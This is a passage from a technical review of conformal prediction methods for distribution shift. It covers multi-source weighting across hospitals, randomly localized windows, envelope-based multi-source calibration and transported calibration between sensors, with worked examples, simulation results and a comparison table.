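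The simulation had three classes and about 100 labelled test cases in each. The new method's average coverage was 93.2% with the true weights and 90.3% with estimated ones. Weighted conformal prediction, which assumes that the relationship between features and label is the same in both populations, had 86.9% and 81.1%. Calibrating on the labelled test cases alone gave 88.5%, which is unexpectedly low because ordinary conformal prediction reaches its target on average at any sample size. The likely reason is that the rule, as printed, puts the infinite placeholder among the best-fitting scores instead of the worst-fitting ones. This lowers coverage by one or two percentage points in samples this small, and the new method has the same flaw.

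### Missing answers at one hospital

*Multi-Source Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2024) considers a hospital that recorded outcomes for only some of its patients, and constructs prediction intervals for the rest. It assumes that whether an outcome is missing depends only on the hospital and the recorded features, and that every kind of patient has some chance of a recorded outcome. The hospital's patients with and without recorded outcomes then differ by a covariate shift, so the hospital could calibrate on its own patients with recorded outcomes, weighted to correct for the shift.

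Labelled patients from other hospitals can help if the answer depends on the features in the same way everywhere. Under this shared-link assumption, the hospitals may have any mix of patients. The method needs two estimates. One is m(r, x), the probability that a patient with features x has a score of at most r. The other is a weight that says how much more common the features x are among the patients with missing answers than among all the labelled patients. The threshold is the value of r that solves

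average of m(r, X) over the patients with missing answers + weighted average of [1{S ≤ r} − m(r, X)] over the labelled patients = 1 − α.

The first term is a prediction of coverage. The second corrects it by the model's error on patients whose scores S are known.

Suppose that 60% of the patients with missing answers are 65 or over, and that the trial threshold is 16 mmHg. The model predicts that 95% of younger patients and 80% of older ones have errors of at most 16, so the predicted coverage is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 80% = 86%. Among the labelled patients, the actual shares are 93% and 88%. The correction is 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 8 = 4 percentage points, which raises the estimated coverage to 90%, so 16 is the right threshold for 90% coverage.

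Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust. The correction averages zero if the model is right, whatever the weights, and it removes the model's error if the weights are right. Liu and colleagues prove that the error in coverage is of the order of the product of the two estimation errors, plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n. With 10,000 patients, each estimate can be off by about a tenth and the product is only about a hundredth, the same size as 1/√n. With weights alone, the loss of coverage can be proportional to the error in the weights. The doubly robust guarantee is approximate in any finite sample, unlike the guarantee with known weights.

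### Which hospitals to trust

Since hospitals treat patients differently, the shared link often fails for some of them. Liu and colleagues therefore also give a version that decides from the data how much to use each source:

1. Estimate a threshold from the hospital's own labelled patients.
2. For each source hospital, estimate another threshold with a similar formula, as if that source shared the link.
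3. Choose weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, by a regression with a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between a source's threshold and the hospital's own.
4. Use the weighted average of all the thresholds.

If the hospital's own threshold is 20 mmHg and the sources' thresholds are 19, 21 and 45 mmHg, the squared differences are 1, 1 and 625, so the third source gets little or no weight. The hospitals can keep their records on site and exchange only summary statistics.

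The coverage theorem for this version assumes that every source with a different link has zero weight. The penalty should push the estimated weights of those sources towards zero, but the theorem does not cover weights learned from the data.

Liu and colleagues simulated five hospitals in 162 scenarios, with 500 repetitions. In the hardest scenario, with 3,000 patients per hospital, outcomes for the same features were 20 units higher at the source hospitals than at the test hospital, and the noise had a standard deviation of about 1. Their method reached 90% coverage, varied less than calibration on the test hospital alone, and gave intervals close to the ideal length of 3.29. Full pooling gave intervals about five times as long when the score was the absolute error, and its coverage was too low when the score was the error divided by an estimate of the spread.

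Such large differences are easy to detect. Even the scenario that Liu and colleagues call a weak violation has a difference of 7 units, seven times the noise. A difference of half a unit would be much harder to detect, although a difference too small to distinguish from the noise in the hospital's own threshold would do limited harm.

The paper's real-data example uses 3,457 Norwood operations, which are high-risk heart operations on infants, from across the United States. The median hospital stay was 40 days, and 752 stays had no recorded length. Each of four regions served in turn as the test population. For one patient in the South, the 80% interval was more than 30 days shorter than the interval from the region's own data alone. The paper shows intervals for only four patients, and their true lengths of stay are missing, so the example gives no evidence about coverage.

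The user can therefore notice when a source has a different link, because the test population has labelled patients to compare with. A false assumption about the missing answers is harder to notice, and Liu and colleagues say that this assumption is untestable. If lengths of stay were missing mainly for the children who stayed longest, and the recorded features did not explain this, every threshold would be too low, but the comparison between hospitals could still look normal.

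### When the test population has no labelled cases

Without labelled test cases, the link must be assumed. Doula (2026), in *Conformal Calibration Transfer*, proves that if a method has 90% coverage for every possible link, then for some test population its prediction sets contain on average at least 90% of all possible answers. The argument is the same as the earlier one for arbitrary test populations. Unlabelled features do not help, because they look the same whatever the answers are.

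Researchers have proposed several assumptions that link the source and target populations. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Regression under Target Shift* (2025) extends label shift to numerical answers, assuming that the features for any given answer have the same distribution in both populations. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026), Siahkali, Verma and Gupta calibrate on unlabelled test cases, using the classifier's predictions as labels, and assume that the features within each class have shifted by a limited amount. Their method reduced the loss of coverage on shifted images but produced larger prediction sets.

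The most common assumption is covariate shift, but the user must usually know or estimate the likelihood ratio between the populations. A method that uses only cases close to the new one can avoid this requirement.

### A window in a random place

Suppose a clinic wants the threshold for a 70-year-old to reflect patients of a similar age. The obvious idea is to calibrate on patients within five years of 70. But the new patient is then always at the exact centre of the window and the others are not, so they are not exchangeable. Hore and Barber (2023), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, cite earlier results that the coverage of this approach can be arbitrarily high or arbitrarily low. Their remedy, randomly localized conformal prediction, moves the window:

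1. Draw a random age within five years of the new patient's, say 67.
2. Calibrate on the patients within five years of 67, that is, from 62 to 72, with the usual placeholder for the new patient.

This works because patients of every age from 62 to 72 were equally likely to produce the centre of 67, and nobody else could have. Given that centre, the new patient is therefore a random patient aged 62 to 72, just like the calibration patients in the window.

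In general, a kernel H(x, x̃) gives the probability density of drawing the centre x̃ for a case with features x. Given the centre, the density of the new case's features is proportional to the original density times H(x, x̃). The original density cancels in the likelihood ratio, leaving only the known kernel. The method is therefore weighted conformal prediction with exact weights, and average coverage is at least 1 − α. Coverage is also approximately right within groups that span a much wider range of feature values than the window. However, because the centre is drawn at random, two analysts can report different intervals for the same patient.

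### Calibrating where the most similar cases are

Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury (2026), in *Multi-source conformal prediction*, extend this to several source populations. They assume that the answer depends on the features in the same way in all of them and in the test population. The method needs only the features of the new case:

1. Draw a random centre near the new case's features.
2. In each source population, fit a model and a score on one part of the data.
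3. Still on that part, compute the average kernel value at the centre. With a plain window, this is proportional to the share of the population's cases inside it.
4. Pick the population with the highest average.
5. Calibrate on the other part of that population's data, with kernel weights and a placeholder.

Each source can train its own model without sharing data. Step 4 compares the share of each source's cases that fall inside the window, so a small hospital with 5 of 30 cases inside is chosen over a large one with 1,000 of 10,000. However, five calibration cases are too few for a finite 90% interval. Hore and colleagues suggest, as future work, combining several sources near the new case.

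With one population, the original density cancelled exactly. It does not cancel here because the new patient comes from the test population and the calibration patients come from the selected source. Even if the two populations have the same distribution of blood pressure at each age, their scores will differ if patients in the window are mostly 72 in the test population and mostly 62 in the source. A narrower window reduces this mismatch but leaves fewer cases for calibration.

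To describe which test populations the method can handle, Hore and colleagues define an envelope distribution. At each feature value x, take the largest of the source densities, and divide by a constant B so that the total probability is 1:

f̄(x) = max_k f_k(x) / B.

B is 1 if all the sources have the same feature distribution and K if the K sources do not overlap. For three normal distributions with variance 1 and means −2, 0 and 2, B is about 2.4. The test population may have any feature distribution that puts no probability outside the envelope's support.

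This is a much larger class than the mixtures that group-weighted and federated methods allow. For example, a population with a narrow bell curve around 1 is not a mixture of those three normal distributions, because every mixture of them is at least as spread out as any one of them. But the sources have plenty of cases near 1, and under the shared link that is enough to predict there.

With a plain window of radius h, coverage is at least

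1 − α − 1/n − 2Lh(1 + 2G/B) − p,

where n is the number of training cases in the smallest source. L limits how fast the source and test densities can change relative to the envelope, and G is the highest ratio of the test density to the envelope. The term with h comes from the mismatch inside the window. The last term, p, is the probability that the random centre falls where no source has more than a share 2√(2 log(2Kn)/n) of its cases inside the window.

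The bound shows where errors come from but is too loose to give a useful number in most applications. With ten sources and 2,500 training cases in each, the share in the last term is about 19%. With several features, only a very wide window would contain that many cases, and a wide window makes the term with h large. The user also cannot calculate L or G without knowing the test population. Under further smoothness assumptions, coverage at a given feature value approaches 1 − α as the data grow and the window shrinks slowly enough.

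### Results beyond mixtures and within them

In the main simulation, each of the ten source populations had 5,000 cases with five normally distributed features. Each source had low means for a different pair of features and high means for the other three. The test population was an equal mixture of ten similar distributions, but with a different gap between the high and low means, so it was usually not a mixture of the sources. Coverage stayed close to the 90% target throughout. Taking the largest or the average p-value over the sources instead gave nearly 100% coverage and much longer intervals.

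Hore and colleagues then varied how much the ten sources differed. When the sources were identical, coverage became too high as the test population moved away from them. When the sources differed more, coverage stayed near 90% and the intervals were shorter, because together the sources spanned more of the feature space. Differences between populations therefore help under a shared link, although they cause most of the trouble elsewhere in conformal prediction.

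On satellite images from five world regions, with 62 classes of land use, the method covered 88.6% of cases over 50 repetitions, with a median of 7.1 classes per set. Coverage was near or above 90% in Africa, the Americas and Oceania, and lower in Asia and Europe. On a US survey of medical expenditure, with white and non-white respondents as the sources, overall coverage was between 89.4% and 89.8% in three panels, with about 88% for white respondents and 90% to 91% for non-white respondents. It stayed stable when the share of white respondents in the test data varied from 0 to 100%. In both data sets the test cases came from the source populations, so the method was tested on populations that are not mixtures of the sources only in simulations. The shared link is true by construction in those simulations.

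If the link is false, coverage can be far too low, as in the earlier example where a threshold from A covered only 42% of the cases in B. The user cannot detect this without labelled test cases. With several sources, the user can at least check the assumption among them, since under a common model their scores should have the same distribution wherever their features overlap. Disagreement is a good reason not to use the method, but agreement does not prove that the test population has the same link.

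By contrast, a lack of similar cases is easy to see, because when the selected source has no calibration cases near the new one, the placeholder receives nearly all the weight and the interval is infinite.

### The same object seen by two sensors

Reweighting requires both populations to have the same features, and they no longer do once an organisation replaces a sensor. The organisation may have labelled images only from the old sensor, along with unlabelled pairs of images of the same scene, one from each sensor. Doula's transported conformal calibration uses the pairs to learn a map from old images to new ones. It applies this map to the labelled old images, scores the results with the classifier for the new sensor, and sets the threshold from these scores.

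The converted images are imperfect, so the method compares the classifier's uncertainty on them with its uncertainty on real new images. It takes the largest gap by which the real images look harder, adds an allowance for the sample size, and subtracts the total, δ⁺, from α. If α = 0.1 and δ⁺ = 0.03, it calibrates at 93% rather than 90%. The key assumption is that the gap between the true scores exceeds the gap in uncertainty by at most a small amount ε. Then, if δ⁺ is no larger than α, coverage is at least 1 − α − ε with high probability over the unlabelled data.

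Doula tested 328 combinations of data sets, image corruptions and versions of the map. Without the correction, coverage was more than one percentage point too low in 11 of them. The correction restored it in all 11 but made the sets 1.8 times as large on average. It can also enlarge sets unnecessarily. For a change from radar to optical images, coverage was already 90% with 1.04 classes per set, and the correction raised these figures to 99% and 2.51. There δ⁺ was 0.32, larger than α, so the theorem guaranteed only about 68%. An alternative that reweights the converted images gave smaller sets, but its guarantee requires exact weights.

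A large δ⁺ indicates that the conversion is poor. A more dangerous failure occurs when the classifier is equally confident on both kinds of image but more often wrong on the real ones. The threshold is then too low, δ⁺ stays small, and the user can detect the problem only with labelled images from the new sensor.

| Method | Data needed from the test population | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
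| Score from the sources (Gazin and colleagues) | labelled cases, at least nine for 90%, and the new cases' features | no link needed for coverage | at least 1 − α |
| Stable conformal prediction (Min and colleagues) | a few labelled and many unlabelled cases | no link needed for coverage; similar scores for given features needed for stability | 1 − α within a chosen tolerance |
| Posterior drift (Wang and Qiao) | some labelled cases | known weights within each class; same ranking needed for small sets | at least 1 − α, apart from the misplaced placeholder |
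| Multi-source conformal inference (Liu and colleagues) | some labelled cases and the features of the rest | answers missing at random; same link in the sources that get weight | 1 − α in the limit of large samples |
| Multi-source randomly localized (Hore and colleagues) | the new case's features | same link everywhere; sources with similar features | 1 − α minus error terms that the user cannot calculate |
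| Transported calibration (Doula) | unlabelled pairs | the classifier's uncertainty reveals the mismatch, up to ε | at least 1 − α − ε with high probability, if δ⁺ ≤ α |
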